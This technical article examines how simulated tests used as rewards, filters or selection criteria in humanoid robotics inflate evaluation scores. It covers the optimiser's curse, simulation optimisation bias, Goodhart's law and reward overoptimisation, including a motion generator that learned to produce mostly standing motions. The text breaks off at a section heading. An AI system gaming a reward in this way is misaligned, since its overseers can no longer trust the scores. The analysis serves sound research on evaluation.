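# Simulated tests used as training rewards in robotics, and what this does to evaluation

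## How a simulated test becomes a training signal

Engineers test robots and self-driving systems in simulation before testing them in the real world, and sometimes instead of doing so. A program computes how the machine would move, collide or fall, and a scoring rule turns the result into a number. Developers also use such tests to build the system. They train it to score well, clean its training data with the test, or use the test to choose which version to keep. This is convenient, but it makes the finished system's score harder to interpret, because the developers have already worked to raise it.

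In one test from humanoid robotics, a simulated humanoid tries to follow a reference motion, which lists where each part of the body should be at each moment of, say, a walk that ends in a wave. *RL from Physical Feedback* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) counts the attempt as a failure if the robot's average deviation from the reference passes 0.5 metres at any moment, or if its root (roughly the pelvis) pitches beyond a set angle, as happens in a fall. Any other attempt counts as a tracking success.

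*Ada-BFM* (2026), on humanoids that cross terrain and handle objects, gives an exact version of the distance rule. At each time step t, it takes the distance between each of J body links and the place where that link should be, and averages over the links. The motion passes if even the largest of these averages stays within the limit:

max over t of (1/J) · Σⱼ ‖pⱼ(t) − pⱼ,ref(t)‖ ≤ 0.5 m

When the robot also moves an object, the object must stay within 0.4 m of its own reference path.

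The half-metre limit is a convention, and other papers use different ones. *Track Any Motions under Any Disturbances* (2025) sets the limit at 0.2 m for either average joint position or root height. *Towards Adaptable Humanoid Control via Adaptive Motion Tracking* (2025) allows 1 m and applies the limit only at keyframes. For *SONIC*, a large NVIDIA controller, Luo, Yuan and colleagues (2025) measure only height. The robot fails if its root, a hand or a foot is more than 0.25 m too high or too low. It can therefore drift sideways across the floor and still pass, which suits a controller that does not try to hold a global course. These choices matter more when researchers train a controller against the rule, because nothing in the training then rewards what the rule leaves out.

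A simulator is a program that computes, step by step, how a modelled robot and its surroundings move under forces. MuJoCo, Isaac Gym and Isaac Lab are common simulators for humanoids. A policy is the function, usually a neural network, that turns what the robot senses into motor commands. A tracker is a policy for following a given reference motion, and a motion generator is a model that produces these reference motions, usually from a text prompt.

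A reward is a number that scores an attempt. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts, and training adjusts it to make high-reward attempts more likely. Post-training means further training of an already trained model, here with scores from a simulator. To keep the model from losing what it learned earlier, developers often subtract a penalty that grows as its output probabilities move away from the original model's. The penalty applies equally to real improvements and to tricks that work only in the simulator.

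### Four routes into development

The most direct way to turn a simulated test into a training signal is to use its result as the reward. Yue and colleagues, for instance, give a motion generator a reward of 1 if a tracker completes the generated motion in simulation and 0 otherwise.

A simulated test can also shape training less visibly, by filtering the training data. *Learning Human-to-Humanoid Real-Time Whole-Body Teleoperation* (2024) describes a "sim-to-data" procedure for cleaning a large collection of human motions. The procedure trains a simulated imitator with access to exact positions and velocities that a real robot would lack, and treats any motion the imitator cannot follow as implausible. Huang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *OMG*, used a similar filter to assemble more than 1,000 hours of humanoid motion. They ran each motion in MuJoCo and rejected it if the robot stayed fallen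 for more than ten consecutive frames, where "fallen" meant a root height below 0.20 m, a tilt above 85 degrees, or a milder combination of the two. The generator trained on this collection receives no reward from the test, but every example it learns from has passed, so the test still shapes what it produces.

Filtering of this kind does not always beat human judgement. *EGM* (2025), which presents another humanoid tracker, first trained a policy on a small set of hand-screened motions, then used that policy to remove motions with high tracking errors from a larger collection. This left 10,393 motions, about 27 hours. *EGM* still used the small set for final training because it gave better results, which the paper attributes to that set's quality and diversity.

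The third route selects among the model's outputs without changing the model. In best-of-N selection, the developer draws N candidates and keeps the one with the highest score. *Sample, Simulate, Select* (Memmesheimer and Behnke, 2026) draws eight motions for a text prompt, runs them in simulation with the tracker that also drives the real robot, and keeps the one that the tracker executed best. If any of the eight stays upright, the procedure finds it, so the success rate after selection is by construction the generator's best-of-eight ceiling. The paper presents it as such.

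Finally, developers can use the test to choose among versions of the system. A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved during training, and a long run produces many. In *WireCraft*, a simulated benchmark for handling cables, Zhu, ElMallah and colleagues (2026) shortlist three checkpoints by how often the robot brings a connector near its socket. For policies that learn from demonstrations, they then report the best result among the three. Developers can also use test results to choose a design. Luo and colleagues compared networks of 1.2, 16 and 42 million parameters on motions absent from training, and simulated success rose from 98.0% for the smallest to 99.6% for the largest. The comparison is legitimate, but anyone who keeps the largest network because it scored best has also used the test motions to select a design, even though no network trained on them.

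### What an evaluator consists of

Here, "evaluator" means the whole test setup, which has four parts: the test inputs (prompts, motions or scenes), the simulator, the controller that executes the output, and the scoring rule. Each can change while the others stay fixed.

*SONIC-K1* (2026), which adapts the NVIDIA controller to a smaller humanoid, happens to separate two of them. In Isaac Lab, the policy succeeded 98.7% of the time under a rule that requires only that the robot stay up, and 93.1% under a stricter rule that also limits the error in foot position to 0.2 m. In MuJoCo, it succeeded 98.4% of the time under the lenient rule. For this policy, then, changing the rule lowered the success rate by 5.6 points, compared with 0.3 for changing the simulator.

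An independent evaluator uses a simulator, controller or scoring rule that played no part in training or selecting the system. The term is incomplete unless the writer specifies which part differs, because changing each part exposes different errors.

| Test run after training | Inputs | Physics | Controller | Scoring rule | What can still inflate the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training score, reported again | same | same | same | same | all of the errors below, plus fitting to the particular inputs |
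| Held-out inputs | new | same | same | same | physics errors, quirks of the controller, gaps in the rule |
| Held-out inputs, second tracker | new | same | new | same | physics errors, gaps in the rule |
| Held-out inputs, second simulator | new | new | same | same | errors common to both simulators, quirks of the controller, gaps in the rule |
| Real robot, same rule | new | real | same | same | gaps in the rule |
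| Real robot, separate judgement of the task | new | real | same | new | gaps in the new rule |

The row for held-out inputs deserves the most attention because machine-learning researchers use this safeguard first. Held-out inputs are prompts, motions or scenes not used in training. They show whether the system has learned something general or has only fitted its training examples, but they can miss errors in the simulator. Suppose the simulated floor grips better than any real floor, and a motion generator has learned from its reward to produce very sharp turns. New prompts will produce new sharp turns, and the simulated floor will hold under those too. The system will have generalised a habit that depends on a mistake in the simulator.

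Huang and colleagues evaluate on motions unseen in training and execute them with a pretrained tracker, which appears to be different from the simple joint controller used in the data filter. However, the reported fall rate still depends on root height and tilt, the same quantities that decided which motions entered the training data.

### Three ways for a good score to mislead

Chance is the simplest reason a score can change when the policy hasn't. A policy that succeeds 80% of the time will often score 76% or 84% over 100 independent trials. Memmesheimer and Behnke report that 83.5% of their unselected motions ended upright on 200 prompts, with a 95% interval from 77.7% to 88.0%. On 4,184 prompts, 80.5% ended upright, and the interval narrowed to 79.3% to 81.7%.

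Running more trials in the same simulator reveals this failure. If the old trials were used to pick the winner, the new ones must be fresh, because picking the highest of many noisy scores favours the lucky ones. *Sharing Corrections across Tasks* (2026), a study of corrections to pretrained robot policies, shows how little can separate two checkpoints. Compared with the checkpoint its developers preferred, a later one lost three successful episodes on a mug task and one on a hammer task, and gained one on a switch task. The developers then ran six finalists on 100 scenarios per task and reported the scores of the one they selected. They say that their intervals reflect only the uncertainty from the limited number of scenarios. The intervals do not account for variation between training runs or for the selection.

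Running more trials in the same simulator does not remove simulator error, because each trial repeats it. *Imitating What Works* (Zhai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) teaches a robot arm from videos of people. In its simulator, the object attaches rigidly to the gripper as soon as the gripper reaches the grasp position, so it cannot slip. This is deliberate, because the simulation is meant to test whether a grasp permits the movement that follows, while a separate program looks for stable grasps. For drawing on a whiteboard, the policy passed 13 of 14 simulated trials. On the real arm, it succeeded in 12 of 20 trials with the better of two methods for extracting motion from video, and in none of 20 with the other. The simulated trials also used recorded scenes that had already passed a feasibility check, so the gap cannot be attributed to slipping alone.

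Repeating a test on the real robot can reveal simulator error. A second simulator is a cheaper check, but it exposes only the errors that the two simulators do not share. Pass or fail results alone can miss important differences. Luo and colleagues ran the same 124 motions both ways and counted 124 successes in simulation and 123 on the robot. The average position error of the upper body rose only from 21.8 to 22.2 mm, but that of the feet rose from 29.0 to 53.7 mm. A limit of 0.25 m is far too coarse to detect this increase, which matters to anyone who needs careful foot placement.

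The controller can introduce similar errors. If a tracker cannot follow a motion, the motion may be impossible, or the tracker may be weak. The sim-to-data procedure counts every failure as a fault in the motion, on the assumption that its privileged imitator performs as well as any available tracker. Running the motion with another tracker can help test this.

Even a test on hardware can use an incomplete criterion, which gives an accurate score but omits something that matters. *Retargeting Matters* (2025), which compares ways of transferring human motion to a humanoid, warns that its success rates "do not paint a full picture". A policy had only to reach the end without falling, and some did so with considerable tracking errors. In the cable benchmark of Zhu and colleagues, a policy that worked from camera images brought a box-shaped connector to within 2 cm of the socket in 41.7% of trials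 but inserted it in 6.3%, so the reaching score alone would be badly misleading.

Finding this failure requires measuring something else or watching the robot. Yue and colleagues found that a generator rewarded only for tracking produced mostly standing motions, whatever the prompt asked for. A real robot would presumably stand just as well, so it would also get full marks if the tracking test were repeated on hardware. Memmesheimer and Behnke call their own "upright" rule a proxy and add a second rule, which compares the robot with its reference and does not depend on whether the robot is standing. The two rules agreed on 98.4% of 33,472 simulated runs. The second rule can also score push-ups and lying down, which they had to exclude from the upright test because a robot that follows those prompts does not end up on its feet.

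Simulator error and incomplete criteria make optimisation hazardous. Evaluator exploitation is a rise in score that comes from the evaluator's errors or omissions rather than from better behaviour. It requires no intent, since training strengthens whatever earns reward. Gain transfer is the share of an improvement that remains under an independent evaluator. If post-training lifts success from 50% to 90% in the training simulator, and from 50% to 70% in another one, half of the gain has transferred. Some of the lost half may come from ordinary sensitivity to changed physics rather than exploitation, and the success rates alone are not enough to separate the two causes.

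### Double use as ordinary practice

Using one evaluator both to optimise and to report is common, and researchers often say openly that they do it. Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *EgoEngine*, convert first-person videos of people into demonstrations for a robot with dexterous hands. From a video they recover the path of an object, such as a mustard bottle. They then search in simulation for robot actions that move the simulated object along the same path. With e_p for the object's position error, e_R for its rotation error and two weights λ, the combined error and the reward at each step are

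e = √(λ_p · e_p² + λ_R · e_R²) and r = C − e

where C is a limit. If e exceeds C, the run ends. The optimisation adds auxiliary terms, among them a bonus when the thumb and another finger touch the object together, and, for the real-robot tasks, penalties for jerky actions and for straying from the human movement.

The evaluation in simulation drops the auxiliary terms and keeps r, with the same early stop. A trajectory succeeds if it reaches the end of the reference without crossing the limit. On the paper's own recordings, the success rate was 0.90, compared with 0.10 when the robot replayed the human motion without refinement. Dropping the auxiliary terms is sensible, because a bonus for touching the object should not count as moving it correctly. However, the evaluation still uses the central term of the objective, on the same clips and in simulation. The 0.90 is therefore best read as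 the share of optimisation problems that the method solved. That is worth reporting for a system whose product is the trajectory itself, and the lack of held-out inputs is not a defect.

Liu and colleagues also anticipated one form of exploitation. For a knife that presses on a plate, they set a tight rotation limit of 0.9 radians, about 52 degrees, so that the optimiser could not meet the objective by tilting the blade away from the surface. Other tasks have limits of 1.2 or 1.5 radians. For the real-robot tasks, where the object paths come from noisy video estimates, the limit is 2.5 radians, about 143 degrees, so the score depends little on how the object is turned.

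They then trained policies on the generated demonstrations and ran them on a real robot. Each task had its own definition of success; the bottle, for example, had to stand stably on the plate after release. Success rates were 0.40 for the bottle, 0.35 for a drawer, 0.60 for a hammer and 0.70 for a watering task. These rates are not directly comparable with the earlier 0.90, because the robot was running a learned policy instead of the optimised trajectories. The real-robot runs did, however, show problems that the simulated score missed. Some of the drawer failures came from touching too early or letting go too late, which the researchers trace to the contact bonus. The simulated evaluation had removed that bonus from the score, but the bonus still affected the robot's behaviour.

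*ConTrack* (Liang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) follows the same pattern. They train a separate policy for each clip of hand motion, with a reward for keeping the object on its reference path, and score it on that clip with limits of 0.10 m and 1.00 radian. They also report finger error and agreement with the human's contacts, which guards against a policy that moves the object correctly with a strange grip, though the reward also includes terms for hand pose and contact. Every test run starts at the first frame, while training often restarts in the middle of a clip.

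One good reason to train on simulated tests is that they are quick to run. Memmesheimer and Behnke need about three seconds on one processor core to simulate a five-second clip, and Luo and colleagues could test their controller on 68,326 simulated motions from a single public dataset, compared with 124 on the physical robot. *RACE* (2026), which proposes a way to rank checkpoints from recorded trajectories, notes that training loss does not reliably identify the best checkpoint, and that testing every candidate on a real robot takes a lot of robot time and human effort. Simulated runs are also repeatable, so two policies can be tested under identical conditions, and a fall doesn't damage a physical robot.

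If the same tracker will later drive the robot, testing whether it can follow a motion can also measure almost exactly what the developer needs to know. A less relevant measure would not be better just because it was independent. Zhai and colleagues found in hardware trials that filtering movements in simulation can help. Their filter discarded between two and six of 50 recorded movements, depending on the task and the tracking method. With one method, removing these failures raised the real robot's success on pick-and-place from 6 of 20 trials to 16 of 20. With the other, success on stirring rose from 8 of 20 to 18 of 20. Drawing did not improve with either method. The arm succeeded in 12 of 20 trials with one and in none with the other, whether or not the movements were filtered.

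## Why the best-scoring policy is overrated

A developer who tests several policies and keeps the one with the highest score should expect that score to be too high, even if the test treats every policy fairly. Suppose eight policies each succeed exactly half the time, and the developer tests each in 20 episodes. If F(k) is the chance that one policy succeeds at most k times, the chance that all eight do so is F(k)⁸, and the expected number of successes for the best of them is

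Σ (1 − F(k)⁸), summed over k = 0 to 19, ≈ 13.2

The winner is therefore expected to score about 0.66, although no policy's true average is above 0.5. In more than a third of such contests, the winner scores 0.70 or higher. This happens because the winner was partly lucky, not because the simulator is faulty. When retested on fresh episodes, the winner scores 0.5 on average. Longer tests also reduce the error, and with 200 episodes per policy the expected top score falls to about 0.55.

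Anyone who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to be worth less than its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. Decision analysts call this the optimiser's curse. *The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) illustrates it with three options that are all worth zero, where each estimate has a standard deviation of one. The highest estimate then averages 0.85. The average gap between the chosen option's estimate and its true value shrinks as the options' true values move apart, though more slowly than the paper first reported. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction raised the gap from 0.22 to 0.54 for options whose true values are 1.0 apart.

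The highest score tends to overstate the quality of the policy that earned it, but that policy may still be the right choice. The overestimate is largest when the policies are equally good, and in that case no choice is a mistake. A developer can sensibly choose a policy by its score but would be wrong to report that score as the policy's quality.

### Simulation optimisation bias

Training a policy in simulation involves choosing from far more candidates than comparing eight finished policies, because the algorithm searches over every setting of a neural network. Nobody knows a robot's exact masses, friction and delays, so developers often train in many copies of the simulator with different values for these parameters, a method called domain randomisation. A policy's score can then be inflated by a lucky choice of simulators as well as by lucky episodes. *Domain Randomization for Simulation-Based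 Policy Optimization with Transferability Assessment* (Muratore, Treede and colleagues, 2018) studies the resulting overestimate, which it calls simulation optimisation bias. *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning* (Muratore, Gienger and Peters, 2019) extends the theory and tests it on hardware.

Let ξ stand for one set of physical parameters, and J(θ, ξ) for the total reward that a policy with network parameters θ can expect in that simulator. J(θ) is the average over the whole distribution of simulators. Training has only n of them to work with, so it maximises a sample average:

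Ĵₙ(θ) = (1/n) · Σᵢ J(θ, ξᵢ)

For any policy fixed in advance, this average is right in expectation. Now take θ*, the policy that is truly best over the whole distribution. Whatever simulators come up, the highest sample average must be at least as high as the sample average of θ*, because θ* is one of the policies in the running. Averaging over all possible draws gives

E[max Ĵₙ(θ)] ≥ E[Ĵₙ(θ*)] = J(θ*) = max J(θ)

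The difference between the two ends is the simulation optimisation bias. It is zero only if θ* has the highest score, or ties for it, in essentially every sample. The policy that scores highest on the sample is overrated by at least this much, because its true value cannot exceed that of θ*.

Using more simulators helps because the expected highest average score cannot rise as the number of simulators, n, grows. A policy's average score over n + 1 simulators equals the average of n + 1 smaller averages, each leaving out a different simulator. Choosing the best policy separately for each smaller average gives a result at least as high as choosing one policy for all of them.

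Muratore and colleagues illustrate the bias with a person strapped into a catapult on either Mars or Venus. The person doesn't know which planet it is and must set the spring to keep the expected height of the flight as low as possible. With the paper's values, the best setting gives an average height of about 30 m. If the person instead picks the setting that does best over 30 random draws of the planet, its average height in that sample is about 0.9 m lower than any setting can really achieve.

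### How SPOTA decides when to stop

Nobody can compute the bias directly for a real training problem, because that would require the true optimum. The SPOTA algorithm (Simulation-based Policy Optimization with Transferability Assessment) estimates a related quantity, the optimality gap. This is how far a candidate policy θᶜ falls short of the best one:

G(θᶜ) = J(θ*) − J(θᶜ)

The estimate replaces both terms with averages over n sampled simulators:

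Ĝₙ(θᶜ) = max Ĵₙ(θ) − Ĵₙ(θᶜ)

If the candidate did not train on those simulators, its own average is unbiased, while the maximum is too high by exactly the simulation optimisation bias. On average, then, the estimate overstates the gap by that amount, which is the safer direction for an error. SPOTA uses it as follows:

1. Draw a few simulators, five at first, and train a candidate policy on them with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm.
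2. Draw a new set of simulators and train a reference policy on it, starting from the candidate's parameters. Do this 20 times, with new simulators each time.
3. Run the candidate against each reference in the simulators where that reference trained, with identical starting states and sensor noise. The reference's lead estimates what the candidate loses in a simulator it has never met.
4. If the candidate wins, the reference has probably settled on a poor solution. Substitute another reference that does better in that simulator, or count the gap as zero.
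5. Resample the measured gaps 1,000 times with replacement, and compute an upper 95% confidence bound on their mean. The bound is twice the original mean minus the 5th percentile of the resampled means.
6. Stop if the bound is no higher than a chosen threshold β. Otherwise, increase the number of simulators and train a new candidate.

Once the procedure stops, the candidate should lose no more than β, with about 95% confidence, when it moves to other simulators from the same distribution. Muratore and colleagues set β at 50 for one task and 60 for the other. These limits are fairly tight, since each time step earns a reward of at most 1 and an episode lasts up to 2,000 or 2,500 steps. The final bounds were 46.42 and 55.14. The procedure takes extra computing time because every round trains 21 policies and keeps only one.

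The hardware tests used two small laboratory machines, one that tilts a plate to bring a ball to its centre and one that moves a cart to hold a pole upright. Muratore and colleagues compared SPOTA with two other methods. The first was ordinary PPO, trained in a single simulator with the manufacturer's parameter values. The second was EPOpt, which also randomises the simulator but concentrates on the cases where the policy does worst. They ran each policy 40 times on the ball machine, from eight starting positions, and 10 times on the cart. The PPO policies had solved both tasks in simulation, but on the real machines they succeeded in only two of the ball trials and none of the cart trials. The policies trained with randomisation transferred to the real machines in most cases.

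These results are good evidence for randomising the simulator, but much weaker evidence for the stopping rule. EPOpt has no such rule and also transferred, and the comparison did not include SPOTA trained without the rule. The results are also dated, since direct transfer has now worked on far more complicated machines, such as the humanoid on which Luo and colleagues completed 123 of 124 motions in 2025.

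The confidence bound depends on the assumption that the real robot resembles some simulator in the distribution, and better hardware results do not remove that assumption. On the cart, every policy did noticeably worse than in simulation. Muratore and colleagues suspect the cause was a badly worn plastic gear wheel, as their simulator did not model this wear. The 2018 study used no hardware, but trained policies in one physics engine, Vortex, and tested them in another, Bullet. The learned policies did worse after the switch, though randomisation reduced the drop in performance. As Muratore and colleagues point out, even changing engines breaks the assumption behind the bound, because the two engines process parameters such as friction differently.

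### An error that fresh episodes repeat

Suppose a developer has 100 policies and runs each for so many episodes that luck no longer matters. Each score is the policy's true quality plus an error that the simulator makes about that particular policy. Let quality follow a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.1, and let the error be independent of it, with mean zero and the same standard deviation. The scores then have a standard deviation of

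√(0.1² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.141

The 100 policies' scores are normally distributed with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.141, and true quality and error contribute equally to the spread. The highest of 100 normal draws is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the top-scoring policy scores about 0.5 + 2.51 × 0.141 ≈ 0.855. On average, half of its lead over the mean comes from error, so its true quality is only about 0.677.

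Rerunning the winner in the same simulator gives 0.855 again, because the error is specific to that combination of policy and simulator. A developer who ran fresh episodes, as the example of the eight policies suggests, would therefore be falsely reassured. A second simulator with unrelated errors would give 0.677 on average. Selection raised the score by 0.355 and quality by 0.177, so the gain transfer is one half.

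The choice was still worth making, since a policy picked at random would be worth 0.5. There is also a standard correction, which pulls each score towards the average:

expected quality = 0.5 + w · (score − 0.5), where w = σ²(quality) / (σ²(quality) + σ²(error))

Here w is one half, which turns 0.855 into about 0.677. Smith and Winkler's remedy is similar. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a statistics blog post with the same title as their paper, describes their method as hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which estimates such averages and spreads from the data. In robotics, w is hard to estimate because it depends on the size of the simulator's errors. Tests in one simulator show how widely the scores vary, but not how much of that variation is error. Only a different measurement can separate the error from the real variation.

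The normal distribution also makes the example mild. With 1,000 policies, the winner would score about 0.96 and have a true value of about 0.73. Testing more policies widens the gap between score and true value, but it still finds better policies. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) studies this model, in which a measure equals the goal plus an error, and finds that the result depends on how common extreme errors are. If the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, higher scores among the top scorers go with lower true values.

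Extreme errors are plausible in a physics simulator, where a rare fault in the contact calculations can greatly inflate a policy's score. Suppose one policy in 100 triggers a fault that guarantees a perfect score of 1, whatever the policy's quality. A search over 100 policies will include at least one of these about 63% of the time, and will nearly always pick one when it does. When this happens, the chosen policy's expected quality is 0.5, no better than that of a policy picked at random.

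### When more optimisation makes the robot worse

These effects are known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. It is popularly stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four mechanisms. The hundred policies are an example of one of these, regressional Goodhart, in which selecting for a high score also selects for error. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this unavoidable with any inexact measure.

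In extremal Goodhart, optimisation moves the system into conditions where the measure no longer tracks the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds its design limit. A simulator calibrated on ordinary walking may be wrong about a foot that strikes the floor very hard. A learned simulator may be wrong about any movement unlike its training data. *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats regressional Goodhart as easier because Bayesian correction can handle it, whereas the sharp change in the extremal case is hard to anticipate.

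Causal Goodhart occurs when someone raises the measure in a way that doesn't affect the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example from language models. Longer answers may tend to be better because they contain more information, but a model trained against a scorer that has learned this pattern can raise its score just by writing more. Similarly, Yue and colleagues' motion generator raised its tracking success by producing mostly standing motions. Adversarial Goodhart involves another agent with goals of its own, such as a research team that tunes its system to a public test set.

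In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) explain geometrically why true performance can first rise and then fall. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. These frequencies form a point in a many-dimensional space, and the points for all possible policies form a solid with flat faces. Each reward function corresponds to a direction in this space, and a policy's expected return depends on how far its point lies in that direction. The angle between the training reward and the true reward measures how much the two disagree.

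Training starts inside the solid and moves in the direction of the training reward. If the angle between this direction and the true reward is less than 90 degrees, true performance improves as well. Eventually the path meets a face and slides along it in whichever direction still raises the training reward. This new direction may lower true performance while the training reward keeps rising. The path turns again at each further face, which increases the risk.

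Karwowski and colleagues ran experiments on small gridworlds and on random and tree-shaped decision problems. In 19.3% of them, optimizing the training reward further eventually made the policy worse by the true reward. They made the training rewards by blending the true reward with another random one, so the figure doesn't predict how often this would happen with robots. The scores in the other 80.7% may also have been inaccurate, because a score can exaggerate an improvement even when the policy doesn't get worse.

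Their remedy is to stop training early. Let J₁ be the return under the training reward R₁, let η be a policy's point in the space, and let θ now stand for an upper limit on the angle between the two rewards. Training stops at the first step i for which

[J₁(πᵢ₊₁) − J₁(πᵢ)] / ‖ηᵢ₊₁ − ηᵢ‖ < sin θ · ‖MR₁‖

The left side is the gain in score per unit of change in behaviour. On the right, ‖MR₁‖ is the size of the training reward after removing any part that cannot affect how policies rank. Once the left side drops below the right, some true reward within the permitted angle could be falling, so training stops. In the experiments, this rule prevented every fall in true performance, but stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment.

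The guarantee fails if the true reward lies at a larger angle than the θ the developer chose, and the outcome can then be as bad as with no rule at all. Setting θ too large only makes training stop sooner than necessary. Training also stops too soon if the optimiser's gains do not diminish steadily, because the proof of optimal stopping assumes that they do. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from a costly but trustworthy assessment, such as expert judgement. For a robot, the developer would also have to estimate the frequencies η from many runs, which is slow and noisy.

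This theory also assumes that the training reward and the true reward apply to the same world, with the same physics, so the rule addresses gaps in the scoring rule but not errors in the simulator. SPOTA varies the physics and takes the reward as given, so it has the opposite limitation. Each method also needs information that the training simulator cannot supply, either about the true reward or about the real robot.

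### Precedents in evolutionary robotics

Researchers who evolved robot controllers met these problems in the 1990s. In *Noise and The Reality Gap* (1995), Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey evolved neural networks to control the Khepera, a small two-wheeled robot. They built a simulation from measurements of the real robot and ran it with no noise, with noise at the measured level, and with twice that level. They did five evolutionary runs at each level for each of two tasks, avoiding obstacles and driving towards a lamp. They then rated, out of ten, how closely the real robot's behaviour matched the simulation.

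| Task | No noise | Measured noise | Double noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding obstacles | 6.2 | 8.0 | 6.8 |
| Seeking light | 5.6 | 7.8 | 5.4 |

These are subjective averages over five controllers each, but individual failures show how the evolved controllers relied on the simulation. One controller, evolved in a simulation without noise, turned exactly 90 degrees every time, which took it round the arena indefinitely and earned a good score. The real robot's turns varied slightly, so it left that circuit and ran into things because the controller was effectively blind on one side.

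Another controller relied on excess noise in its simulation. It steered towards the lamp with two sensors, placed so that both were barely lit when the robot faced the light. In the simulation with double noise, random fluctuations occasionally pushed both readings high enough to drive the robot forward. The fluctuations on the real Khepera were too small to do this, so the robot jittered from side to side, approached the lamp very slowly and sometimes backed away into the wall. Adding randomness to a simulation is therefore not always cautious, because a policy can come to depend on the randomness too.

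Jakobi later used noise more deliberately, varying the poorly modelled parts of a simulation so much between trials that a controller relying on them could not score consistently. In Jakobi's *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis* (1997), controllers that scored reliably under these conditions proved extremely robust on real robots. One steered a robot towards a triangle and away from a square. Domain randomisation applies much the same idea to the parameters of a physics engine, and Muratore and colleagues trace its beginnings to the 1995 experiments.

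Koos, Mouret and Doncieux (2013) proposed in *The Transferability Approach* that the most efficient solutions in simulation often exploit badly modelled phenomena, so that a high score conflicts with good transfer. Their algorithm therefore optimises both performance in simulation and an estimate of how closely the simulated behaviour will match the real one. It learns to predict this match from a small number of trials on the robot, and keeps controllers that offer a good compromise. Koos and colleagues used an earlier version in 2010 to evolve walking for a real four-legged robot with eight joints. Unlike more simulation, the hardware trials give direct information about the simulator's errors. But because the algorithm selects for predicted transfer, its prediction for the final controller is likely to be too high, and that controller still needs a test on the robot.

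### Searching for the reward itself

The same bias can enter when developers look for a good training reward. A reward for a difficult task usually combines several terms, such as distance to an object, smoothness and contact, and finding a useful combination takes a lot of trial and error. *Eureka* (2023) uses a language model to write reward functions as code. Reinforcement learning trains a policy with each one, and a separate task score measures how well the policy does. The model then revises the more successful code, and the process repeats. While reinforcement learning optimises each reward, this slower outer loop optimises the task score by choosing the reward.

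The results were strong for 2023. *Eureka*'s rewards matched or beat those written by human experts on every task in one simulated benchmark and on 15 of 20 dexterous-hand tasks in another. Most of *Eureka*'s rewards correlated only weakly with the human rewards they outperformed. The main experiments used GPT-4. Results were worse with GPT-3.5, but its rewards still matched or beat the human ones on most tasks in the first benchmark. Far more capable models have since replaced both, so developers can now run a much stronger search of this kind.

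The task score is not an independent check, even though no policy in such a system trains on it directly, because the outer loop keeps whichever reward produces the highest task score. Training new policies with the winning reward, from new random starting points, would remove the part of its lead that came from a lucky run. But if the reward won because it leads policies to exploit a fault in the simulator, the new policies will probably exploit the same fault.

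## A motion generator rewarded for tracking success: RLPF

Yue and colleagues reward a motion generator for tracking success, a method they call RLPF after the title of their paper. They tested the trained models in a second simulator. They also repeated the training with a different tracker, and without the part of the reward that depends on the text. Each comparison changes a different part of the evaluator, so together they show more about where the improvement came from than any one of them could alone.

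### From a sentence to a pass or fail result

The motion generator is a language model, LLaMA2-7B, that produces motion the way it produces text, one token at a time. A separate network, the motion tokenizer, learns a codebook of body movement patterns. Its encoder converts a motion into a list of codes, and its decoder converts codes back into motion. Yue and colleagues added the codes to the language model's vocabulary and trained it to predict the right codes for a written description. The training data came from MotionX, a collection of 81,082 motion sequences, some from high-quality motion capture and others from rougher estimates based on video.

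Post-training repeats the following steps:

1. The model receives a prompt, such as "a person jumps forward once", and generates 20 candidate motions.
2. A program adapts each motion from a human body to the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with different proportions. This is called retargeting. The program uses a standard model of the human body, reshaped so that 14 of its parts, such as the pelvis, knees and hands, lie as close as possible to the robot's. It then adjusts the pose until the parts line up throughout the motion.
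3. A tracker tries to make a simulated G1 follow the retargeted motion in Isaac Gym.
4. The motion earns a tracking reward of 1 if the attempt succeeds and 0 if it fails, under the half-metre and pitch rule described earlier.
5. The training algorithm makes the better candidates more likely and the worse ones less likely.

The tracker follows the design of ExBody2, an earlier humanoid controller. Yue and colleagues first trained a teacher in Isaac Gym with information that only a simulator can supply, such as the exact friction and the true velocity of the robot's root. They then trained a student to reproduce the teacher's actions using only what a real robot can sense. Both learned from AMASS, a large motion-capture dataset. The student outputs target positions for 23 joints, and its weights stay fixed while the generator trains.

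Freezing the tracker keeps the reward stable, but the reward then measures what this particular tracker can do. Yue and colleagues list this as a limitation because they trained the tracker on a limited, fixed dataset.

### Keeping the motion tied to the text

The tracking reward depends only on the motion, not the prompt, so a perfectly executed walk earns the full reward even when the user asked for a jump. Yue and colleagues therefore added a second reward, based on two neural networks called encoders. One, Eₜ, converts a description into a list of numbers called an embedding, and the other, Eₘ, does the same for a motion. Training pulls the embeddings of matching descriptions and motions together and pushes those of mismatched pairs apart, up to a set margin.

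If t is the prompt, m the recorded human motion that belongs to it and m̂ the generated motion, the two versions of this reward are

text alignment = −‖Eₜ(t) − Eₘ(m̂)‖²

motion alignment = −‖Eₘ(m) − Eₘ(m̂)‖²

Text alignment compares the generated motion with the prompt, while motion alignment compares it with a recording of a person doing what the prompt describes. Yue and colleagues omit the minus sign from both formulas, which as printed would reward motions for being far from the text. This is presumably a mistake, because the distances fell in training. The same terms appear with the minus sign in *Learning Generalizable Human Motion Generator with Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a computer animation paper that Yue and colleagues cite.

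The settings list a weight of 10 for tracking and 2 for alignment. Yue and colleagues trained separate models with text alignment (RLPF-TA) and motion alignment (RLPF-MA).

### How GRPO uses the rewards

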